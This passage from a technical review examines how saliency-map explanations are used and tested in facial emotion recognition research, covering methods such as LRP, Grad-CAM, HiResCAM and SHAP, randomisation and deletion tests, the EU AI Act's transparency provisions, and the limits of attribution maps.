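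Khorrami and colleagues then checked the resemblance against the action unit labels in CK+. For each filter and each action unit, they compared how strongly the filter responded to pictures with that movement and to pictures without it. If $Q(a)$ is the share of pictures with the movement that produce a peak response of $a$, and $R(a)$ is the same share for pictures without it, the difference between the two distributions is:

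$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R) = \sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{R(a)}$$

The result is zero if the movement makes no difference to the filter and grows as the two distributions become more different. AU12 gave the largest value for three of the ten filters. For others, the largest value came from the nose wrinkler (AU9), the upper lid raiser (AU5) or the mouth stretch (AU27). In most cases, the action unit with the largest value agreed with the picture of what activated the filter.

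This is better evidence than a visual impression, because human coders assigned the action units without reference to the network. But CK+ required AU12 for the label "happy", so any filter that helps separate happy faces from others is likely to correlate with AU12, whatever exactly it responds to. A filter may also respond strongly to a movement but have little influence on the final score.

Heatmaps of individual outputs followed a year later. In *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network*, Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues (2016) trained networks on 2,222 photographs to predict people's ratings of how attractive, happy, confident and intelligent each face looked. They used LRP to explain the predictions. The maps for happiness highlighted the mouth, especially the teeth in a smile, as well as the cheeks, the nostrils and the outline of the eyebrows.

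They also proposed a way to interpret such maps. If most of the relevance falls on features that psychologists consider important, they wrote, "we conjecture" that the network uses a more human-like strategy than one that responds to some random artefact. As a check, they covered the mouth, the right eye or both eyes in one person's photograph with skin colour. Only covering the mouth lowered the happiness score significantly, and covering the eyes sometimes raised it. One face is a small sample, but the check tested what the network did when the supposedly important part was missing. Later papers often used the same interpretation without doing such a check.

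In *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions* (2019), Weitz, Hassan and colleagues applied saliency maps to a clinical problem. Nurses often have to judge the pain of patients who cannot speak, and people easily confuse pain with other expressions. The researchers retrained a face recognition network to tell pain from happiness and disgust, using videos of volunteers who felt real pain from a heat device on the arm but posed the two emotions. On the best of five test splits, the network was right 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. It classified 28% of the happy faces as pain.

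To find out why, Weitz and colleagues ran four versions of LRP on two pictures of the same person in pain. The basic version gave a noisy outline of a face, and two others gave much clearer patterns of red and blue. In one of the clear versions, mostly the same areas (the eyes, nose and mouth) counted towards both "happiness" and "pain", which Weitz and colleagues thought might explain the low accuracy. By contrast, the segments LIME ranked as most important included areas outside the face, and in one picture part of the neck. On pictures from other collections, the LRP maps highlighted the nostrils for pain, the eyes and mouth for happiness, and the nose and eyes for disgust.

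Many papers did not compare two methods. Doing so here revealed a disagreement that nobody could settle by looking at the maps. The patch on the neck could be an artifact of how LIME divides the image into segments. The network could also have used that region, since the pain videos came from a different part of the dataset than the posed emotions and it may have picked up some difference between the recordings.

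Around the same time, heatmaps began to appear in papers mainly about accuracy. *Facial Expression Recognition Using Residual Masking Network* (Pham, Vu and Tran, 2026) is a typical case. It was posted later, but its dataset and comparisons date from about 2020. The network reached 74.14% accuracy on FER2013, a collection of small grayscale face images from the web, slightly more than the other networks they tested. A short section then presents Grad-CAM heatmaps of some test images. Red often appears near the mouth or the eyes, and Pham and colleagues infer that these are "the essential facial areas" behind the network's decisions.

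An area of the face is essential only if the network fails without it, which can be tested by covering the area and running the network again, as Arbabzadah and colleagues did with the mouth. A red area on a saliency map doesn't show this. Rescaling gives any map with positive evidence a red area, and it can easily fall on the eyes or mouth because they fill much of a tightly cropped face.

The conclusion also matches the view Pham and colleagues started from, that most cues lie in the eyes and mouth while the hair and jawline contribute little. They designed their network to concentrate on important regions, so a heatmap that marks the mouth in red looks like a sign that the design worked. They attribute most of the network's errors to wrong labels or unclear faces, but they don't use the heatmaps to support this, although explanations would be most useful for errors.

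Other researchers intended the same figure for users. Rathod, Dalvi and colleagues (2022), in *Kids’ Emotion Recognition Using Various Deep-Learning Models with Explainable AI*, considered explanations essential for gaining users' trust. They wrote that users who find the features behind each emotion can understand the reason for it. They produced maps for six networks with Grad-CAM and two related methods. According to Johnson and colleagues, they evaluated the maps by reviewing a few examples per network, which did not test the claim about users.

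One exception to this casual use was *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition* (Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues, 2020), which used boxes around facial regions to measure where the relevance in LRP maps fell. The network was as accurate as the best of its time, but the measurements showed that it might be ignoring relevant parts of the face. Someone who had just picked a few attractive maps for a figure could easily have missed this.

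### Why researchers chose this format

The reviews record which methods researchers used but not why, so any account of the causes involves some guesswork. Convenience is the best-supported explanation. Weitz and colleagues did not need to program LRP or LIME because free versions of both already existed for the software they used. Methods developed for photographs of objects also work on photographs of faces without modification. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of a neighbouring field, links the dominance of Grad-CAM and SHAP there to their compatibility with many models and their intuitive visuals. This explanation is an interpretation of how often the methods were used, not a tested result, but it also fits emotion recognition.

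Saliency maps probably became common partly because they are quick to compute. Speed cannot be the whole reason, because LIME is far slower than Grad-CAM and still appears in four of the 15 post-hoc papers that Johnson and colleagues reviewed. Researchers may save more work by not having to run a human study, since a figure with four coloured faces requires no participants, ethics approval or statistics.

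Faces also suit the format. Anyone can name the part of a face under a red blob, and Johnson and colleagues consider heatmaps of raw images easier to interpret than heatmaps of sound. Action units give researchers a technical vocabulary for the same places, so a blob at the corner of the mouth can pass for AU12, even though AU12 is a movement and the blob marks only a place. Whether this influenced anyone's choice is conjecture. Heatmaps are also common in dentistry, where *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counts 76 uses of explanation methods, of which 36 were Grad-CAM and 9 were attention maps. Dentists have no action units, so the format does not depend on them, though dentists can still name the teeth under a blob.

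Another likely cause, also conjectural, is that emotion datasets contain nothing that could contradict a map. They record a label for each face, and sometimes its action units, but not which pixels a network used. A researcher can therefore find a plausible explanation for almost any map. Weitz and colleagues saw relevance on the eyes, nose and mouth and took it as a possible reason for their network's mistakes, while Pham and colleagues saw red on the eyes and mouth and took it as the basis of their network's decisions. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but if researchers can use much the same map to explain poor performance in one paper and good performance in another, they have little reason to stop using saliency maps.

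The demand for transparency is a well-documented motive, because researchers state it themselves. Weitz and colleagues wrote that people do not blindly trust a system they do not understand, and Rathod and colleagues also appealed to trust. Johnson said in the interview with TRR 318 that emotion recognition is now highly regulated under the EU AI Act, with strict requirements for transparency and interpretability.

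### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces or voices. The Act's preamble excludes the detection of physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. So the distinction Barrett and colleagues insisted on, between describing a face and inferring a feeling, has legal consequences.

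Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Annex III lists other emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties on documentation, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Those duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new date for Annex III uses as 2 December 2027. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some police work.

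The Act does not require a saliency map or any other particular format. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14, on human oversight, mentions interpretation tools and methods without naming any. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A heatmap could help an organisation comply with Article 13, but only if it helps staff interpret the output. It seems less suited to Article 86. If border officials turned a traveller back partly because of an emotion score, she would learn little about the score's role in that decision from a heatmap of her face.

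The format did not come from the Act either. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, five years after Arbabzadah and colleagues published their heatmaps. At most, it gave researchers another reason to keep using the method.

### Spectrograms and animal faces

A spectrogram is an image, so a network designed for photographs can process it, and the software that makes saliency maps for photographs can also make them for spectrograms. *A Systematic Review of Interpretability and Explainability for Speech Emotion Features* (Jayasinghe, Wong and Nugaliyadde) lists saliency maps among the standard explanation methods for speech emotion recognition, along with SHAP, feature importance plots and attention models.

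Heatmaps seem less dominant in research on speech than in research on faces. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026) reviews 30 studies of deep learning on voices in health care, covering psychiatric, neurological and voice disorders. Six used Grad-CAM heatmaps, eight used ablation, which removes part of the input or the model and measures the effect, and nine used t-SNE, which plots recordings as points and places those the network treats as similar close together. In most studies, researchers interpreted the explanations by eye, and in none did they evaluate them with the clinicians or patients who might use them.

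One reason may be that a heatmap on a spectrogram is hard to read. It might highlight a patch around 2,000 hertz, 1.3 seconds into the recording, which means nothing to most people. The clinical review notes that linking such a patch to something audible, like a tremor on one syllable, is harder than spotting a visible tumour on an X-ray. *Audio Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for explanations that people can listen to, partly because visual ones can require expertise. This gives some support to the idea that saliency maps spread in work on faces partly because faces have parts people can name. However, Johnson and colleagues also describe explanation methods for sound as less developed than those for images, which could produce the same difference.

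Some systems apply attribution to the audio itself. *Bridging Text and Speech for Emotion Understanding*, published in 2025, combines integrated gradients with occlusion, which masks one stretch of the recording at a time and records the change in confidence. If masking half a second lowered the output for "angry" from 0.7 to 0.4, that half second would score 0.3. The paper presents the combination as insight into how the model attends to emotionally relevant cues. Pham and colleagues made a similar inference from red areas. Occlusion can identify a stretch that changes the output, but the score doesn't show whether that stretch contains a raised voice or a click from the microphone.

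Saliency maps have also spread to research on animals, where classifiers are used to detect pain or emotion from the face and body. *A segment-based framework for explainability in animal affective computing*, published in 2025, describes them as among the most widely used explanations and notes that researchers mostly interpret them by eye. It proposes a score for how well a map lines up with meaningful parts of the animal. On three datasets, covering pain in cats and horses and emotions in dogs, the eye area was the most important for the classifiers.

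If biologists already know which part of a cat's face reveals pain, a high score for that part is a reason to think the classifier uses the right evidence. But the framework is also meant for finding new indicators, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. The eyes may be informative in all three species, or many attribution methods could highlight them whatever the classifier does, because they are dark and sharply outlined. The score measures agreement with regions that people chose, which is a form of plausibility, so it cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities.

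## Tests of whether the map reflects the model

An attribution method might highlight the eyes because the classifier relies on them, or because eyes are dark and sharply outlined in almost any photograph. Researchers can check by deliberately destroying what the classifier has learned and drawing the map again. If the eyes are highlighted just as before, the map did not depend on that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea.

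### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues began with the last layer and worked back to the first, drawing a new map of the same picture at each stage. They measured how similar each new map was to the original. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

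In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Since the labels were now meaningless, the network could do this only by memorising them, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. With faces, this would mean labelling people "angry" at random. If a method draws the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map cannot show how anger differs from anything else.

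The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same map even after every weight was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues made by multiplying Grad-CAM by a fine edge map to sharpen it, also barely changed. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat when the labels were random, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

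Integrated gradients maps of a photograph of a small bird still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the signs of the attributions were ignored, but with signs included it dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A display that ignores the sign can therefore look much the same for a working network and a randomised one.

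The bird stayed visible because integrated gradients multiply the slopes by the difference between the picture and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is the picture itself, so random slopes produce a noisy copy of it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the basic version of LRP amounts to much the same multiplication in many networks. Such a map of a face would still look like a face whatever the weights were.

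They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard piece of image software that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network or training. The results looked strikingly similar. To explain why, they worked through a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the borders, the slope of its output at a pixel is:

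$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{(u,v)} w_{uv}\, a_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

The sum runs over the filter's nine cells. The weight $w_{uv}$ belongs to the cell $u$ rows and $v$ columns from the centre, and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. On an evenly lit cheek, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel has the same slope. At the border of the lip, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, which changes the slope and produces a line in the map. This happens even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

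Edges are especially misleading on faces because they run along the eyelids, brows and lips, where most of the movements in the Facial Action Coding System appear. An edge detector's output could therefore easily pass for an expert explanation of an expression.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Critics accept that a map should depend on the network, but they dispute what the tests show about particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures distorts the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network responds to the digit and a trained network uses it, so a method can correctly highlight it for both.

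Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks without this ambiguity. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the two photographs for an untrained network, but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided Backpropagation thus passed the kind of test it had failed before. They concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

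Face datasets resemble the digits more than the espresso pairs, because software has already centred, levelled and cropped each face, leaving little else in the picture. If a map of an expression classifier barely changes after randomisation, the method may be at fault, or the eyes and mouth may be the main things any network would respond to.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in the scoring. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index, contains this factor:

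$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

The covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ measures whether the two maps rise and fall together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. For two maps of pure noise, the covariance is about zero, so the factor is tiny and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and returned random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score. Plain gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

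Binder and colleagues also questioned randomising from the last layer backwards. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of plain skin, no later layer can make the output depend on it, whether trained or random. A faithful map should leave the skin dark in both cases, so the map made after randomising should still partly resemble the original. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising a skipped layer may leave much of the output intact.

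Another test covers parts of the picture and checks whether the output changes as the map predicts. On this test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore does not settle which method to use, although people often cite it as if it did.

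Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the procedure in two ways. The first revision averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each picture before the comparison, to reduce the effect of noise. This made gradient methods look worse and slightly narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

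The second revision drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, $e$ is the map of the trained network and $\hat e$ is the map of the random network. An entropy that rises from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. An edge detector scores exactly zero because its output stays the same, and random dots score about zero because they were already disordered. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best on all four, and none produced maps as disordered as the random networks.

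Even with better scoring, passing the randomisation test shows only that the map changes when the network does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but two maps of random dots would have the same low similarity.

### Heat on parts the network did not use

Grad-CAM passed both of the original tests, yet it can colour regions that had no effect on the output. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this to the step in which Grad-CAM averages the slopes over a whole channel. A small example shows the problem. One channel has a grid with the brows in the top row and the mouth in the bottom row, and the network's last layer gives each cell its own weight:

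$$A = \begin{bmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{bmatrix}$$

The score is the sum of each activity times its weight, which comes to 4, all of it from the mouth. The slope of the score with respect to each activity is that activity's weight, and the average slope is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by that average and returns $\begin{bmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$, so the brows look three times as important as the mouth even though they contribute nothing to the score. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope and returns $\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{bmatrix}$, which is each cell's actual contribution to the score.

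Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM correctly shows which locations the network used, for any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer, provided that the map comes from the last convolutional layer. They found no such guarantee for networks with several layers after it. Most of Gaya-Morey and colleagues' expression networks average each channel before the last layer, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps for them. However, the proof concerns cells in the last convolutional layer's grid, and Zhang and Günther found that in deep face recognition networks a cell can depend on pixels well outside the square beneath it.

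To measure the error in a trained network, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built one whose output could not depend on the bottom of the picture. They modified VGG16, an older network whose convolutional layers feed into several fully connected ones, so that its last grid had 14 rows. They set all the connections from the lower nine rows to zero and kept them at zero during training. The upper five rows still received information from fairly far down the picture, because cells draw on overlapping areas, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output.

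The network still worked, with the correct category among its top five predictions for 87.0% of test photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the block. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made 200 pictures, each with two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the hidden part. They made half of the pictures by combining photographs and the other half with an image generator.

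The score for heat in the hidden part is the square root of the sum of squared heat values there, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. The correct score is zero, and a map with even heat everywhere would score about 0.49. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on the glued pictures and 0.22 on the generated ones. Five other methods in the same family scored between 0.19 and 0.33, and a sixth, EigenCAM, scored above 0.5. HiResCAM scored exactly zero.

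HiResCAM's maps were wrong in a different way. They were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although the network could use more than half of that area through the overlapping cells. A map that was blank over the lower half of a face would suggest that the mouth did not affect the output, when it might have.

This network had a deliberate defect and several fully connected layers, so the figures do not apply to every classifier. The error is still hard to dismiss, because we know which pixels the network used. Grad-CAM made this error despite having passed the randomisation test, which shows how little that test covers.

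### Deleting and restoring pixels

Few networks come with a region that is known to be irrelevant. For ordinary networks, researchers mostly use deletion and insertion scores. In the deletion test, software removes the pixels from the picture in the order of their scores, highest first, and records the network's probability for the label at each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve:

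$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 p_c(t)\,dt$$

Here $t$ is the share of the picture removed. A good map should rank the important pixels first, so a low score is better. If removing pixels in one map's order lowers the probability for "angry" from 0.8 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as each third of the face disappears, that map scores about 0.32. A map whose order lowers it to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.55. Insertion instead starts with a blank or heavily blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high score is better.

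These tests remain standard. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applied them to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. It interprets good scores as evidence that the highlighted regions have a stronger causal effect on the model's responses. This interpretation is fair if removing a region changes nothing else about the picture.

Covering a mouth with a grey patch hides the smile, but it also produces an image unlike the whole faces the network was trained on. As with the fills for LIME and SHAP, the patch itself can affect the output. If the share for "happy" falls, the cause may be the missing smile or the unusual image, and the deletion score mixes the two effects.

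*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes one remedy, called remove and retrain. Researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from all the training images, train a new classifier on what is left and measure how far its accuracy drops. This training makes patches familiar to the new classifier, but it may rely on different features from the original. If the original used only the mouth, the new one can learn to recognise smiles from raised cheeks, and its accuracy may hardly fall even though the map was correct.

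#### A test on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much these choices matter. They tested explanations of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and they removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with a single value: a black far darker than anything in the scans, a white far brighter than anything in them, or the darkest value in the scan being tested. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the image unchanged but excludes the patch from the transformer's internal computation. The table gives deletion scores for three explanation methods and for a random order of removal.

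| What replaced the patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order did about as well as any of the methods. The patches seem to have disrupted the network almost regardless of which parts they covered. With attention masking, the random order scored 0.512 and the stronger methods did far better. A researcher who had used only one kind of masking might have concluded that all the maps were worthless or that some were rather good, depending on which kind they used.

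The order of the top two methods also varied, but the differences between them were smaller than the margins of error. The gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM was larger, and Grad-CAM did better, although HiResCAM is the one with a proof. That proof covers certain convolutional networks, and the model tested here was a transformer.

Grad-CAM draws a separate map for each label, which gives it an advantage over attention maps when the score tracks one label's probability. Poolpol and colleagues removed this advantage by averaging each method's maps over the three labels, ignoring the sign of the slopes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.413 of ordinary attention rollout.

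The study covers one task and one network, which was right on only 57% of the test scans. Its main lesson for faces is that deletion scores for most still-photograph expression classifiers depend on some kind of artificial patch or blur, because those classifiers are convolutional and can't use attention masking.

### When two methods explain the same output

Saliency methods often produce different maps, as LIME and LRP did for a face in pain in Weitz and colleagues' study, so it matters which method a researcher chooses.

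How often maps disagree depends on the methods, the network and what counts as a disagreement. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, with five workers judging each pair. Each pair had a Grad-CAM map and a HiResCAM map of the same picture and label from the same network. The workers saw one highlighted area as bigger than the other in 71% to 94% of their answers, depending on the kind of object, and in 88% for pictures of people.

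This is a high rate for two methods that differ in a single step of arithmetic. But it measures differences in size, and two highlighted regions of different sizes can still lie on the same object. It also applies to a network that Draelos and Carin had modified so that the methods could differ. On a standard ResNet, the two methods produce the same map, so the rate would be zero.

The workers also tended to prefer Grad-CAM, the less accurate map. For pictures of people, 65% of answers chose Grad-CAM as more focused on the person, and 22% chose HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's blobs were usually larger and rounder, so they covered more of the object, whether or not the network had used it.

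Deletion scores cannot always settle a disagreement between maps. In the breast study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout scored almost equally well but produced visibly different maps of scans without a lesion. Two maps can also differ because they measure different things. A plain gradient measures the effect of tiny changes in brightness, while SHAP estimates the effect of removing whole segments, and a network may be insensitive to the first and very sensitive to the second. A user who sees only one heatmap cannot tell that another method would have coloured a different part of the face.

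### What researchers have tested on emotion classifiers

The experiments above used networks for objects, digits, scans and, in Zhang and Günther's case, the identity of faces, but none used an emotion classifier. Johnson and colleagues' review found hardly any such checks in emotion recognition. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024), an earlier paper from Nahulanthran's group, found very few publications on explaining expression recognition. In the two it described as most relevant, the authors themselves had judged the explanations.

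More recent comparisons have mostly measured properties other than whether the map reflects the model. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME on classifiers for two face datasets, FER2013 and RAF-DB. It reports that SHAP's maps were more consistent and reliable, and that they emphasized the mouth, eyes and cheeks, in line with the action units. Consistency is useful, especially since LIME's maps vary from run to run, but an edge detector is also perfectly consistent, and its output doesn't depend on the model. Agreement with the action units shows only that a map is plausible.

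Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe LIME as offering "locally faithful explanations". Local faithfulness is the aim of LIME's simple model, but how well that model fits can differ from face to face. Even if it fits perfectly, it describes how the network responds to faces with segments blacked out, and the network may respond differently to whole faces.

The scoring system in *A segment-based framework for explainability in animal affective computing* also measures plausibility, so it has the same limitation when researchers use it to choose between methods. Draelos and Carin argued against choosing any explanation method by how well its maps overlap with expected regions. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a truthful map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train, so a researcher who scores maps by overlap would reject it. They would accept overlap with an expected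 region, such as the eyes, as evidence about the classifier once the method has been proven faithful for the network in question.

In 2016, Arbabzadah and colleagues ran a check in which they covered parts of one person's photograph, and this is still the closest thing to a deletion test on an emotion network.

Researchers could borrow better tests from neighbouring fields. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) adapted deletion and insertion to networks that identify people, by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how far recognition accuracy fell. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) compared LIME, SHAP and several gradient and class activation methods on datasets where the correct explanation is known. For expressions, a researcher could train a network on pictures of two faces, only one of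 which determines the label, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso and the baboon. The network could reach high accuracy only by using that face, so highlighting on the other would count as an error.

#### The case for the maps

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that faithfulness is a property of a method applied to a particular network, so failures elsewhere do not discredit a map that has passed its own tests. For example, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used Grad-CAM to explain a network that recognises hand signs. On 200 test images, Grad-CAM clearly beat a random order in both deletion and insertion tests, which used blur instead of flat patches. When the researchers randomised the final part of the network, the maps became nearly uniform. They also acknowledged that the 14 by 14 grid could not separate individual fingers.

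This is a reasonable defence, and HiResCAM's proof strengthens it for one family of networks. But it requires running the tests on the classifier in question, which researchers in emotion recognition have seldom done. Passing them is also not enough to show that the map is right. Beating a random order is a low bar, since a map that always highlighted the middle of the hand might do it too. On faces, a fixed blob over the mouth could beat random pixels on most smiles without reflecting anything about the network.

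Deletion scores are also averages, so a method can do well over 200 images and still do badly on twenty of them. The user of an emotion classifier sees the map of a single face, which could be one of the twenty. The bad cases may well include the faces the classifier gets wrong, but researchers would have to report scores for correct and incorrect outputs separately to show this.

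## What an accurate map still leaves out

Even if a saliency map has passed every available test and each number in it is correct by the method's own definition, it shows only how much credit each part of the face gets for the output. It does not show the rule that turned those parts into a label, and very different rules can produce the same map.

### Two rules with the same map

Take two tiny classifiers that detect surprise from an open mouth, $m$, and raised brows, $b$. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first classifier needs both features, while the second needs only one of them:

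$$f_{\text{both}} = m\,b, \qquad f_{\text{either}} = m + b - m\,b$$

Suppose one classifier returns 1 only if a face has both an open mouth and raised brows, and another returns 1 if it has either. Otherwise they return 0. On a face with both features, the mouth's SHAP value is the average of what it adds when it is revealed before the brows and when it is revealed after them. The mouth adds 0 before the brows and 1 after them in the first classifier, and 1 before and 0 after in the second. The average is 0.5 in both cases, and the same is true of the brows, so the two classifiers have identical SHAP values for this face.

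Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same result. They fade in both features together, so that $m = b = \alpha$ along the path. The slope for the mouth is $\alpha$ in the first classifier and $1-\alpha$ in the second:

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Neither method is wrong, since the two attributions add up to the full rise from 0 to 1. But if the person puts a hand over her mouth, the first classifier's score falls to 0 and the second's stays at 1. Someone who had seen only the maps could not predict which score would fall.

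Many other rules produce the same map. Let $a$ be the score when only one of the two features is present. The SHAP value of the mouth is then $\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $a$ is. A classifier that averages the two features has $a = 0.5$, and its SHAP values are also 0.5 and 0.5.

| On a face with both features | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 |
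| SHAP, mouth and brows | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, mouth and brows | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Plain gradient, mouth and brows | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Fall in score after covering one region | 1 | 0 |

Plain gradients and covering one region at a time do distinguish the two classifiers, but for the second they give only zeros, as if no part of the face mattered. *Deep-Emotion* (2019), which presents an expression network, interprets such zeros the same way, stating that a region is not very important if removing it does not affect the prediction. By this reasoning, neither the mouth nor the brows would be very important to the second classifier, although covering both together brings the score down to 0.

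*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) offers better terms for the difference. Each feature is necessary but not sufficient for the output in the first classifier, and sufficient but not necessary in the second. A Shapley value averages how much a feature adds to the sufficiency of random sets of other features, so it doesn't show which case produced it.

Running the model more times can recover the distinction. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes a scheme for models that take two inputs, such as a picture and a text. It runs the model on each input alone and on both together, then compares the answers. If each input alone reproduces the joint answer, either was enough, and if neither does, the model needed both. A face divided into two regions would need only three runs, but twelve regions would need more than 4,000 to test every combination. *Did the Model Use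 That?* (2026), a study of language models, treats re-running a model without an item as the reference standard for that item's influence, and notes that items that matter only jointly have to be tested in combination.

Real expressions involve such combinations. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) calls specific combinations of action units the physical evidence of an expression. The CK+ rule for "surprise" required either AU5 or both AU1 and AU2. If a classifier followed that rule exactly and a face showed all three movements, the SHAP values would be 2/3 for AU5 and 1/6 each for AU1 and AU2. AU5 would get four times as much credit as AU1, yet removing AU5 alone would not change the answer.

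Redundant evidence also seems to be common. *Face Expression Recognition and Analysis* (2012), a survey of older systems, reports tests with 78% accuracy when only the mouth was visible and 50% when only the eyebrows were. If both tests used the same faces, either region alone was enough to get the right answer for at least 28% of them, though some of those right answers would have been guesses.

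### What a coloured region can stand for

Even for a single region, the map doesn't show which property mattered. It may mark the cheek red because the system responded to the cheek's shape, a crease in the skin, or the skin's colour or brightness. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) note in *SketchXplain* that a user may know where to look without understanding why that region is relevant. Johnson and colleagues call this an interpretability gap, which the user has to fill.

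An accurate saliency map shows which parts of a face affected a classifier's answer but not why, so users can easily assume the wrong reason. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) edited pictures of faces until a smile classifier changed its answer. The edits suggested that the classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. In a test on real people, it labelled someone with high cheekbones as smiling when they were not, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. This demonstration did not measure how often the classifier made the mistake. Still, because a smile raises the cheeks, a saliency map highlighting them would have looked like a sign of AU6, the cheek raiser.

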